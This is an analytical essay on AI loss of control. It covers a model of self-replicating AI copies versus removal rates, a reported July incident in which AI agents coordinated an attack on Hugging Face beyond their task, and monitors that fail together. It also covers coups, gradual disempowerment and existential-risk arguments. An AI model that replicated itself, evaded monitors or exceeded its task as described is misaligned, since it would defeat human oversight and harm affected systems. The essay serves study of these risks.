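A population of copies survives if it grows faster than people remove it. A model with invented numbers illustrates how narrow the margin can be. Suppose the copies double every 10 days when unopposed, and defenders remove a fraction *r* of them each day. The number of copies is then multiplied each day by 2^(1/10) × (1 − *r*), or about 1.072 × (1 − *r*).

| Share removed each day | What happens to the population | Copies after 100 days, starting from 1,000 |
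|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 10 days | 1,024,000 |
| 5% | Doubles about every 38 days | About 6,100 |
| 10% | Halves about every 19 days | About 27 |

The population holds steady if defenders remove about 6.7% of the copies a day. The copies slowly spread if defenders remove slightly less and die out if they remove slightly more, so a modest improvement in removal could decide the outcome.

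The answer also depends on how fast the copies spread. If they doubled every day, defenders would have to remove half of them each day to keep the number steady. Delay would also matter far more, because ten days without a response would let the copies multiply about a thousandfold, rather than only double as in the original example.

The model leaves out several things. The copies would eventually run out of suitable machines, and this would happen sooner if owners repaired the flaws that the copies exploit. On the other hand, defenders would find the conspicuous copies first, so the removal rate would probably fall over time. Dormant copies, or copies in a country whose government refused to help, might never be removed. Nobody knows what the real rates would be, because the only known cases of AI models spreading this way have been on test machines.

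### Why many copies need not mean much power

Even a population of AI copies that nobody could fully remove might have very little power. A million copies of the delivery company's route planner would be a nuisance to the owners of the computers they ran on, but they could still only plan routes. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so if one copy can't solve a problem, the others often can't either. Having more copies helps mainly with work that needs more attempts or can be divided among them.

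There is also a trade-off between how easily a model can spread and how capable it is. A model that fits on one stolen chip is easy to spread but relatively weak. The most capable models may need specialised equipment and much more hardware, which is harder to steal and hide. Companies and governments would also start with most of the world's chips and could guard new ones more closely once they knew about the threat. Air and colleagues warn that this trade-off is not fixed, because small models are improving quickly. In their tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one chip, did as well as GPT-5.4.

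To cause a global loss of control, the copies would have to prevent people from forming, or using, any coalition that could shut them down. They would need something that people couldn't easily take back, such as control of the electricity supply or the loyalty of an army. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such an AI would probably have to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans, and prevent others from taking countermeasures. No replication test measures all three abilities together.

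The physical controls and emergency stocks that Gruetzemacher recommends would make such power harder to gain. He also thinks they might deter a hostile AI by making it less certain that a takeover would succeed. This could work on an AI that weighs its chances before acting. It would not have deterred the agents in July, which were pursuing a better test score and were not planning a takeover.

### How likely experts think it is

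The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI operating "outside of anyone's control" when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which is close to a global loss. It gives no probability for this. Some of the experts it cites think even human extinction is plausible. Others find such outcomes implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it.

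The report also concluded that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities but could not work independently for long enough to cause a loss of control. Part of the evidence for that conclusion is now out of date. Palisade's results came out in May, and in July hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that lasted days. But nobody has shown an agent completing every step against real defences, so the general conclusion holds for now.

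Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reached a similarly cautious view after grading 19 studies. They call loss of control "weakly plausible". Because the two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, they call it "speculative". These grades describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They cover only systems available up to mid-2025, so they don't reflect Palisade's results. Uuk and colleagues also consider loss of control from the developer's point of view, which is closer to a local loss than a global one.

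They add that realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to gather responsibly. No decent researcher would release a replicating agent onto the real internet to test whether anyone could remove it. The lack of proof that an AI could survive attempts to remove it is therefore less reassuring than it would be if researchers could run the experiment.

### Was the July attack a warning shot?

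People who write about AI risk use *warning shot* to mean a small disaster that alerts the world to a larger one in time to prevent it. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling the attack on Hugging Face "a warning shot to not make them smarter". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called the attack a "wake-up call" and expects more such incidents if development continues as it is now.

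John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was less alarmed. He told Ortutay and colleagues that the abilities that let a model attack computers also let it help defend them. He also said OpenAI has always told a story about how dangerous its models are, and that investors take this to mean the models are powerful. Other sceptics found the result unsurprising, given the safeguards OpenAI had switched off.

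OpenAI's financial interest is a good reason to check its account. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved, and outside investigators later examined the agents' records, so the attack itself is not in doubt.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They distinguish an AI's abilities from its power, and argue that people can limit its power with familiar measures such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, without first perfecting its goals. On this view, the July attack is mainly a reason to improve ordinary security.

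The way the attack ended gives them some support. Hugging Face removed the agents without knowing whose they were, much as it might have removed human intruders.

However, both sides could have predicted an incident like this one. If the world is heading for a global loss of control, smaller escapes will probably come first. But every new technology has accidents, even if people eventually learn to manage it well. The July attack is therefore weak evidence for either side. The number of steps agents can complete would be more informative. In July the agents stayed undetected and broke into another company's machines, but there is no evidence that they set up lasting copies, and they did not survive removal. If a model copied its own weights out and kept running for a month while people hunted for it, Soares would have a much stronger case. Several years of widespread use without anything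 of the kind would favour the sceptics.

Even a low chance that any one local loss becomes global might not be reassuring. If each local loss independently had a 1% chance of becoming global, 100 of them would have a 63% chance of producing at least one global loss. If the chance were one in a million each time, the total would be only 0.01%. Nobody has the evidence to choose between 1% and one in a million, and much of the dispute comes from people's different guesses about this chance.

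### Safeguards that fail together

Narayanan and Kapoor's case relies on several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if two of them are AI monitors built on the same model, and whatever fools one always fools the other, all three fail one time in 100.

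Using many copies of one model could make this problem worse. In July, nearly all the agents that had been on the message board for a few hours joined the attack, so their decisions were hardly independent. Another copy of the same model assigned to monitor them might have had the same blind spots. Defenders' tools can also fail together. For example, the safety filters on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to study the attack.

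The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions correlated failures among AI agents as a concern but describes the evidence as limited. The agents in the July attack were exchanging messages, so the attack can't show how often copies would fail in the same way without contact with each other.

Similarity between copies can also help defenders. If one copy has a weakness, the others probably have it too, so a single countermeasure might work against all of them. Defenders shouldn't count on this, though, because even in Palisade's tests the copies set up their new machines in different ways.

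Correlated failure weakens the sceptics' argument mainly where the safeguards are AI models or depend on AI models behaving well, because whatever fools a language model has no effect on a safeguard such as a power switch. A company that wanted its safeguards to be separate would use another developer's model to watch its agents and keep at least one way of stopping them that involves no AI.

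## Cases the distinction does not sort cleanly

Whether a loss of control is local or global depends only on which people can still redirect, constrain or stop the AI. This test works well for an agent that breaks out of a laboratory, but less well when the person in control is a criminal or a dictator, when people lose influence even though every AI is under control, or when two governments claim the same system.

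### A thief with a stolen model

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a powerful model from its developer, runs the copy on his own machines and uses it to attack hospitals. The developer can't stop the copy but the thief can, so the loss of control is local and not global, however dangerous the thief is.

This seems right as an answer to who can stop the AI. If the police arrest the thief and get his passwords, they can end the attacks, which would not be true of an AI that nobody controlled. People in other fields also speak of losing control of something that a criminal has taken. Stix and colleagues found that in defence, "loss of control" can refer to an enemy gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, or to stolen information. In the nuclear industry, it can refer to the loss of a licensed radioactive source, and the licence holder has lost control of the source even if a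 burglar has it.

It is less obvious who the responsible operators are after a model is stolen. The developer still controls the original model, so it has lost control only of the copy. A court might well hold the thief legally responsible for running the copy. But if that makes him the responsible operator, Scherer's definition wrongly implies that there has been no loss of control. The definition needs a small amendment so that, after a theft, the responsible operators are still the people who were lawfully responsible for the system, or for the model it came from, just beforehand. The developer has then lost control of the copy locally. A developer that publishes its weights is in a different position because it has given up control of the copies deliberately.

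Third-party control usually helps. Hugging Face limited the damage in July because it could shut out OpenAI's agents. The thief's control is also third-party control, but it does not help the hospitals, because he will use it to continue the attack. A report of a local loss should therefore include who can still stop the system and whether they are willing to.

The definition should not depend on willingness, though. The thief might change his mind, accept a ransom or make a deal with a prosecutor. If control required willingness, the loss would switch between global and local whenever he reconsidered, even though nobody's ability to stop the AI had changed.

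He may also be the only person who can stop it. If he died without telling anyone his passwords, and nobody could find his machines in time, the loss would become global that day. The hospitals would notice no difference at first, but the police would have lost their best way of ending the attacks.

### A small group that seizes a state

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned that a small group could use AI to seize power in a country. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse to help, but obedient AI could do those people's work instead.

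*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why human help matters even in a dictatorship. A totalitarian state still needs people to staff its security services, and it can't mistreat them too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. The risk of a popular uprising also restrains it. AI could weaken both limits by replacing the staff and by predicting unrest early enough for the government to prevent it.

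Suppose a president who is legally responsible for her army's AI systems orders them to close parliament and arrest her opponents, and they obey. The responsible operator is fully in control of the AI, so there is neither a local nor a global loss of control. Now suppose the firm that built the systems has secretly trained them to obey its chief executive, and he gives the same order. The army has lost control of its systems, so this is a local loss, though the two coups might feel much the same to most citizens.

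The definitions are correct about the AI in both cases, but they leave out what the citizens have lost. Chin and colleagues describe this kind of loss as a trade-off between a government and its people. Voters limit a government by threatening to remove it, while a government can limit voters by, for instance, restricting free speech. If AI helps the government more than the voters, the government gains control at their expense.

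It is better to keep the definition as it is and ask separately to whom the people in control are accountable. Counting a loss as global when no *accountable* human can control the AI would cover the president's coup, but it would make the definition much harder to use. Engineers can test whether the president can switch off the army's systems, but not whether she is the country's legitimate ruler, which may be what people are fighting about. The change would also hide a practical difference between AI that she controls and AI that no one controls, since her opponents could bargain with her, depose her or wait for her to die.

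A coup carried out with AI could also lead to a global loss of control. A president who had replaced her soldiers and officials with AI would have few people left to check what it was doing. If the AI was misaligned, it might be able to take power from her. Its help with the coup would be some evidence that it was aligned, but not much, because an AI that meant to take power later would also have good reason to obey her until then.

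### How people could lose influence without an escape

Kulveit and colleagues use the term *gradual disempowerment* for a way humanity could lose its influence without a theft, a coup or an escape. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because all three depend on human work and thought, so they would fail if they served people too badly. If AI takes over the work, that dependence disappears and deliberate steering becomes harder.

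In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and payment for work has stayed at about 60% of GDP for more than a century. Firms pay people to work, people spend the money on what they want, and other firms compete to supply it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, which left people free to do other work. AI might eventually do almost any mental work better and more cheaply, including any new jobs that appear. A firm that kept people in charge would then lose business to firms that didn't. Unless governments redistributed money on an unprecedented scale, people would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what people wanted.

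Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have a shrinking share of economic power. This might look like an economic boom, because GDP would be growing quickly. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

On this account, culture consists of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, they have depended on people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of a culture, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human communities. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations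 with it, journalists wrote about it, and this material went into the training data of later models. Users could then make other companies' models behave similarly with a few lines of text. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it so easily.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers have had a reason to educate them and allow them some say. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI profits might be similarly independent of its citizens. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to interpret them. Voters could find the resulting laws too complicated to criticise.

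The economic argument seems the strongest of the three, because it relies on ordinary competition. The cultural argument is more speculative. People would presumably still choose much of what they read and watch, and a single odd chatbot is weak evidence. The comparison with rentier states is suggestive, but those states still need human police and soldiers, so they can't show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

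### Would people notice and resist?

People would probably notice that they were losing their jobs and their influence, and they could vote for a government that promised to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures in one domain weaken resistance in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A country that restricted AI might also fall behind its rivals. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail, since many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's money.

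A related objection is that institutions keep one another in check. If the economy stopped serving people, for example, the state could step in. Kulveit and colleagues answer that institutions can corrupt one another as easily as correct one another, and that a remedy may only shift the burden from one institution to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People can now eat without working, but they depend on the state for food, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. They therefore have a greater need for a government that cares about them, just when it has less reason to care. This is a good argument that a basic income would not be enough, but not a good reason to oppose one, because a person with a vote and an income is better placed than a person with only a vote.

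Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this leave out conflict. He says their feedback loops only make matters worse, although people have often resisted new technologies and changed their course. People also act on what they expect, so fear of advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before the technology arrived, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making its customers withdraw their money.

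Jedlička is probably right that events would not follow a smooth decline, and Kulveit and colleagues present the decline as something current trends could produce if people did not intervene. But his point doesn't resolve the underlying difficulty that people often resist by withholding something others need. A strike works because the employer needs the workers. If AI could do their jobs, they could still strike, but the employer might not mind. Resistance would therefore work best early on, when people had suffered least and would find it hardest to agree that anything was wrong.

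The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more sceptical, putting this kind of outcome at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, though this is only a guess. It also raises the question of why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. As in the reply about resistance, they could, provided they acted while they still had influence.

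The post's most interesting objection is that handing decisions to AI might be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might make better decisions and even increase people's effective control over events. This is a fair objection to treating all delegation as a loss. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice still controls his treatment, as long as he can change doctors. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI "delegates" to represent people's interests. They worry that the transfer of power would be practically irreversible, so people who later regretted it could do nothing about it.

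### Why no single AI is out of control

Humanity could become disempowered in this way even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the process "gradual loss of control", but describes it as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single agent or event to blame. For example, a thousand delivery companies could replace their dispatchers with AI planners without any planner malfunctioning or going rogue.

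In a gradual disempowerment, for each AI system there may be some group of people who can control it without unacceptable harm. Even a group that includes every operator might still be unable to control all the systems together without unacceptable harm, because the combined harm may be greater than the sum of the individual harms. If one of a thousand delivery companies switches off its AI planner for a day, it loses a day's business and its customers use another company. If all thousand do so on the same day, the shops run out of food.

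The cost of stopping even one system can also rise over the years. When the delivery company first buys its planner, it can switch the planner off and let its dispatchers take over. Ten years later it has no dispatchers, and a week without the planner would bankrupt it. The off switch still works, but if the company can afford to lose only a day's business, it has lost control of the planner. The loss is local if, say, the planner's supplier could still correct it more cheaply.

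The existing definitions can therefore detect part of the problem, as long as somebody keeps the maximum cost fixed and repeats the test every few years. They can still miss a planner that costs little to switch off but has put every dispatcher in the city out of work. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this wider change more directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

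Widening "global loss of control" to include gradual disempowerment would probably cause confusion. Officials who heard that a global loss had occurred would look for a system to shut down, when the problem was that people had lost the ability to command resources and influence events. Gradual disempowerment is better treated as a separate problem, which may exist with or without a loss of control over any AI.

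### Two governments and one AI

Suppose an AI runs the dams on a river that crosses a border, and each country's law makes its own water ministry responsible for the system. The upstream ministry changes the passwords and locks the downstream ministry out. Under downstream law, the responsible operators have lost control and the loss is local, but under upstream law there is no loss because the upstream ministry is still in control.

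Scherer's definition refers to the people "legally responsible" for a system but doesn't specify whose law decides. The choice of law hardly matters for most systems, but it changes the answer here. Counting both ministries as one group of responsible operators wouldn't help, because under the schema there is no local loss if any part of the group can control the system. The upstream ministry can, so the lockout would not count as a loss for anyone.

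The best amendment is to specify the legal system, as one specifies the time and the cost. Both governments could then agree that the downstream ministry had lost control under downstream law, even while disputing which law should apply. This also fits Chin and colleagues' view that control always belongs to somebody in particular.

Chin and colleagues point out that control is not always *zero-sum*, meaning that one government can gain control without the other losing any. If the dams have two off switches, each ministry can have one. Conflict starts when the upstream ministry wants to hold water back and the downstream ministry wants to release it, because the AI can't obey both.

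Both governments can also lose control at the same time. Suppose each ministry can reverse the other's orders within minutes, so an order lasts only if both agree to it. If a flood is due in six hours and an agreement would take a week, no coalition can control the dams in time. Over that six-hour period, the loss is global, even though both ministries have working passwords. This is the right result because the people in the valley need somebody to be able to manage the water before the flood arrives.

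Shared suppliers could cause a joint loss in a less dramatic way. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of business use of language models through APIs. If both ministries relied on the same company's model, one fault could leave both without a working system.

An attempt to regain control can make matters worse. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a small, repairable fault makes the AI monitoring a country's border unreliable. The government discovers the problem and sends in troops while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring country sees this as aggression, and the two move towards a war that neither wanted. The downstream government might make the same mistake if it sent soldiers to seize the upstream control room.

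### Losing control of an AI and losing control of the future

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, asks what it would mean for AI to disempower humanity and when AI's gaining power would have that result. A philosopher at Oxford, Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

- **Domination** is being subject to somebody else's illegitimate power, where power over people is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't.
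- **Incapacitation** is losing the ability to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter and to form relationships.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Incapacitation and disenfranchisement can occur separately. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People are not incapacitated, but they are largely disenfranchised, since they have no say in most of what happens. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment, partly because the answer may depend on how good the AI systems' civilisation is.

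Bales's third term, disenfranchisement, does not cover the president's coup. He counts rule by a single human dictator as human influence over civilisation, so in his sense the citizens are dominated but humanity is not disenfranchised. This departs from ordinary usage, in which citizens who have lost their say could be called disenfranchised. Scherer's phrase "any human" has the same limitation, because one person's control satisfies it.

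Chin and colleagues consider control at three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. AI can reduce an individual's control even when nobody has lost control of the AI. They cite an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. These people solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. The effect was small and limited to one skill, but it occurred while the assistant was fully under the researchers' control.

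The three scales and Bales's three forms help to show who has lost what in each of the four cases.

| Case | Control of the AI | Individuals | Groups | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model | Local loss only | The thief's victims may suffer serious harm | The developer loses control of the copy | Keeps its influence |
| President's coup | No loss | Most citizens are dominated | Parliament and opposition parties lose power | Not disenfranchised in Bales's sense |
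| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly no loss for any single AI | Some or all may be incapacitated | Companies and governments can't afford to do without AI | Disenfranchised, if the process goes far enough |
| Two governments | Depends on whose law applies | Depends on what happens to the dams | One government may gain control while the other loses it | Keeps its influence, barring a much larger conflict |

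An AI could also escape everyone's control without taking control of the future from humanity. Even if nobody could stop the junk-mail program mentioned earlier, people would still decide how civilisation developed. Bales points out that gaining the ability to do things, which he calls *power-to*, need not come at anyone else's expense. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. Dominating people always comes at their expense, but a very capable AI would not necessarily dominate anyone.

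Bales thinks the argument that powerful AI will disempower humanity requires further assumptions. The most important is that some AI systems will have *broadly scoped* goals, which cover long periods and large scales and can always be pursued further with more resources. A system that pursues as much money as possible, forever, might have a use for the whole economy, while one asked for advice on a single share trade does not. Bales considers the existing arguments that AI systems will have such extreme goals speculative.

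This doubt counts against the scenarios in which an AI seizes power, but much less against gradual disempowerment. Bales notes that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without aiming to, though he leaves that possibility for others to examine. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar scenario, which doesn't need an ambitious AI, only companies and governments that find AI cheaper or more effective than people. For much of the process, these institutions could still switch their AI systems off, so they would have more opportunities to change course than during a takeover, but each might wait for the others to go first.

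## Why global loss is judged far more serious

Scherer treats it as obvious that losing general control of an AI is worse than losing local control. He writes that the general kind presents "far greater public risk". In the post that the IEET republished, Danaher agrees, "assuming the AI is capable of doing serious harm". Neither argues for the ranking, and many readers will feel that it needs no argument.

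Scherer takes the term *public risk* from the lawyer Peter Huber. It means a threat to health or safety that comes from a central or mass-produced source, reaches many people, and is largely beyond the understanding and control of those it endangers. The ranking is therefore about danger to the public. Operators may not care much about the difference between local and global loss. A delivery company that can never use its route planner again has the same problem whether or not the server firm can switch the planner off.

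Danaher's condition excludes harmless programs, such as the junk-mail program that nobody could stop. But it leaves much of the difference in seriousness between local and global loss unexplained, because an AI can do serious harm when only its operators have lost control of it.

The ranking is easiest to defend for a single system. If the delivery company can't stop its planner, the public is better off if the server firm can. Even here there are exceptions, because the only person in control may be a thief who is using a stolen model to attack hospitals. But Scherer and Danaher seem to mean something broader, that global loss of control is a much graver problem than local loss. An argument for that would go roughly as follows:

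1. After a local loss, other people can still correct the system. After a global loss, no one can.
2. Harm that no one can correct has no limit in size or duration.
3. A system beyond all human control would probably pursue aims that conflict with ours.
4. A permanent loss is worse than any recoverable one.
5. The probability of a global loss is not negligible.

Therefore, global loss of control is a far more serious problem than local loss.

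The argument needs a premise about probability because risk depends on likelihood as well as harm, so even a terrible disaster poses no risk if it is certain not to happen.

### Stopping the system in time

If a loss of control is only local, some other group can, by definition, stop the system within the stated time and at the stated cost. That group may not want to, as in the example of the thief, but the time limit is a bigger problem.

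Suppose an AI runs an air-defence battery near a city, and a fault locks the crew out. The air force cuts the battery's power within an hour, but in the first ten minutes the battery shoots down four airliners and kills 800 people. This counts as a local loss if outsiders are allowed an hour to stop the battery, but as a global loss if they are allowed only ten minutes, because nobody could have stopped it that quickly.

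A defender of the ranking might therefore choose the ten-minute standard and count the disaster as global. But short standards also count many trivial events as global losses because they include losses too brief to matter. By a half-second standard, almost any fast machine is beyond human control for most of the time it is running, and usually nothing bad happens. With a long standard, however, some local losses will be disasters.

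A loss of control can be fatal even if it lasts only seconds or minutes. Chin and colleagues cite an Uber test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or predict her path. Only the safety driver could have intervened in that time. Chin and colleagues also cite Air France Flight 447, whose crew lost control after ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors. Neither case involved an AI that had escaped.

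### Harm that nobody can correct

After a global loss, no human decision would limit the harm, but other things might. Machines break, stolen money runs out and tasks end. One of the Anthropic models in the 2026 incidents ended its own intrusion. Nobody could rely on such events, but they show that harm can end even when people do not correct it.

An AI could cause harm for decades only if it could keep itself running. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and for now people provide all of them. If an AI depended on those people, they could stop it by refusing to work, unless it could deceive or coerce them. So an AI would have to do more than evade its pursuers to escape human control permanently.

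Duration isn't everything, either. The total harm depends on how much damage the system does each day as well as on how many days it runs, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Kind of loss | Deaths a day | How long it lasts | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk-mail program | Global | 0 | For ever | 0 |
| Program that secretly alters prescriptions | Global | 1 | 50 years | About 18,000 |
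| Hospital rota program that leaves wards unstaffed | Local | 2 | 3 days | 6 |
| Grid controller that cuts off a country's power in winter | Local | 2,000 | 10 days | 20,000 |

The grid controller kills more people in ten days than the prescription program does in fifty years, although engineers eventually restore the power by hand. A regulator who ranked these cases by who could still stop the system would rate the grid controller as less serious than the junk-mail program.

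The worst possible global loss is still much worse than anything in the table, because a capable system could do a lot of harm every day for a very long time. Whether it would do so depends on its goals.

### Would its aims conflict with ours?

Scherer himself raises the main objection to the premise about conflicting aims. He says that even a general loss of control would not necessarily pose a significant risk, as long as the system's objectives matched those of the public at large. For example, an AI that nobody could stop might work on curing diseases.

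He doubts that anyone could guarantee this, partly because human values are "nearly impossible to define with any precision", so programmers can't write them down. He also thinks that a machine may pursue an objective as written even if it understands what its programmers meant, as in the textbook example about minimising suffering, because it is indifferent to their intentions. Scherer also reports the worry that an AI might improve itself until it was far more intelligent than its creators, which would make its goals even harder to align with theirs.

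The point about indifference still applies. Today's language models are fairly good at working out what people mean, so a crudely literal reading of instructions is less of a danger than it seemed in 2016. But many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

This does not yet show that an uncontrolled system would *probably* have aims that conflict with ours, because a system can fail to share people's aims without opposing them. A route planner whose only goal is to find short routes does not share the public's hopes for the future, but it doesn't threaten them either. As Bales argues, conflict is much more likely if a system's goals are so large that it could always use more resources.

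A better argument is that systems whose aims conflict with ours have more reason to avoid being stopped, so they would probably make up a larger share of the systems that escape all human control than of systems in general. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 very capable systems have conflicting aims, and that 20% of those escape, compared with 1% of the other 900. Then 20 of the 29 escaped systems, or about 69%, would have conflicting aims, compared with 10% of the original group. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever systems with conflicting aims are more likely to escape.

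The same reasoning doesn't apply to systems that get beyond human control without trying. If the only person who knows an AI's password dies, nobody may be able to stop it, but we can't infer anything about its aims from that. An AI with good aims might also resist control sometimes, for example if the person giving it orders had stolen it. So the premise is plausible for systems that resist control, but much less plausible for other systems.

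Even Scherer's benign case has a drawback, because people change their minds about what is good and discover mistakes. An AI that had perfectly absorbed the British public's values in 1850 would have been aligned with the public at the time, but if nobody could alter it, it might still be promoting those values today.

### Parfit, Bostrom and the value of the future

The premise that a permanent loss is worse than any recoverable one is false as stated. The junk-mail program would be a permanent nuisance, and a war that killed half of humanity would be far worse even if the survivors rebuilt everything. People who accept the premise usually have in mind an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

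The best-known argument that extinction is far worse than any other catastrophe comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes it in full. Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he believes most people would disagree.

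With today's population of about 8 billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the final step to extinction would add only 80 million more deaths. Parfit can judge that step the larger loss only because he also counts the people who would have lived later. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a single day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take up less than half a second.

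Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimates how many future lives could be lost. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived about a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average, because 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8. He considers this estimate conservative because it excludes people who might live on other planets and future minds that might run on computers.

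From this he derives *maxipok*, a rule of thumb that those acting for the good of humankind as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He doesn't consider the rule absolute, because morality has other ends too.

Bostrom's argument covers both extinction and futures in which humanity survives but its development stops for good or goes irreparably wrong. It could therefore apply to a global loss of control that left everyone alive. However, he uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, not the biological species. If an uncontrollable AI replaced people and built a civilisation of great value, he might not have to call the result a catastrophe, although most people would, and it would meet the definition of existential catastrophe given above.

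He explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Each assumption is open to dispute. For example, someone who expected most future lives to be miserable would not regard their absence as a loss.

A more common objection is that nobody is harmed by never being born. On this view, extinction is dreadful because it kills 8 billion people and ruins what they were working for, but the 10^16 people who would never be born are not victims, because they never exist to lose anything. Killing everyone would then be only slightly worse than killing 99% of people.

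The usual reply is that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. Suppose a government adopts a policy that will make life much harder in 200 years, and the policy changes who meets whom, so that entirely different people are born. None of them is worse off because of the policy, since without it they wouldn't have existed. The policy still seems wrong. This is a strong reply to the claim that only harm to particular people matters. It is weaker against someone who cares how well future people live but not how many there are, because in the example people are born either way.

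Global loss ranks as more serious than local loss however this question is settled. A global loss that killed everyone would kill 8 billion people who are alive now, and no local loss has killed anywhere near that many. Parfit and Bostrom's arguments make the gap far larger still.

A local loss of control could also lead to an existential catastrophe. If people lost control of an AI weapons system and it started a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovered, the damage would be permanent even though somebody could have regained control by switching off the AI the next morning.

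### Comparing expected losses

The *expected loss* from a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose each year there is a 0.5 chance that local losses of control will kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 lives a year. A global loss of control that killed all 8 billion people would have a larger expected loss if its yearly probability were above 500 ÷ 8,000,000,000, which is about 6 in 100 million.

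| Yearly chance of losing 8 billion lives | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 1 in 16 million | 500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |

If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives count as well, the threshold falls to about 1 in 20 trillion.

The assumed figure for local losses looks high by the standards of 2026, since none of the incidents described earlier is known to have killed anyone. But the example also understates the danger of local losses by leaving out rare disasters. If there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a local loss would set off a war killing 4 billion people, the expected deaths from local losses would rise from 500 to about 400,500 a year. A global loss would then need a yearly probability of about 1 in 20,000 to exceed that figure. The gap between the two problems therefore depends heavily on whether the worst disasters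 could happen while somebody was still able to stop the AI.

Many people distrust calculations of this kind when the probability is tiny. Nobody can judge whether a chance is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million, yet in the first version of the example, that difference decides which problem is worse. The method also seems to give too much weight to any claim with a big enough number in it. Bostrom argues that if there is even a 1% chance that humanity's potential is as large as 10^52 lives, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion lives. Anyone who accepted this could never justify spending money on a hospital if somebody had a far-fetched scheme for protecting the distant future. Philosophers call this willingness to stake everything on tiny chances *fanaticism*, usually as a criticism.

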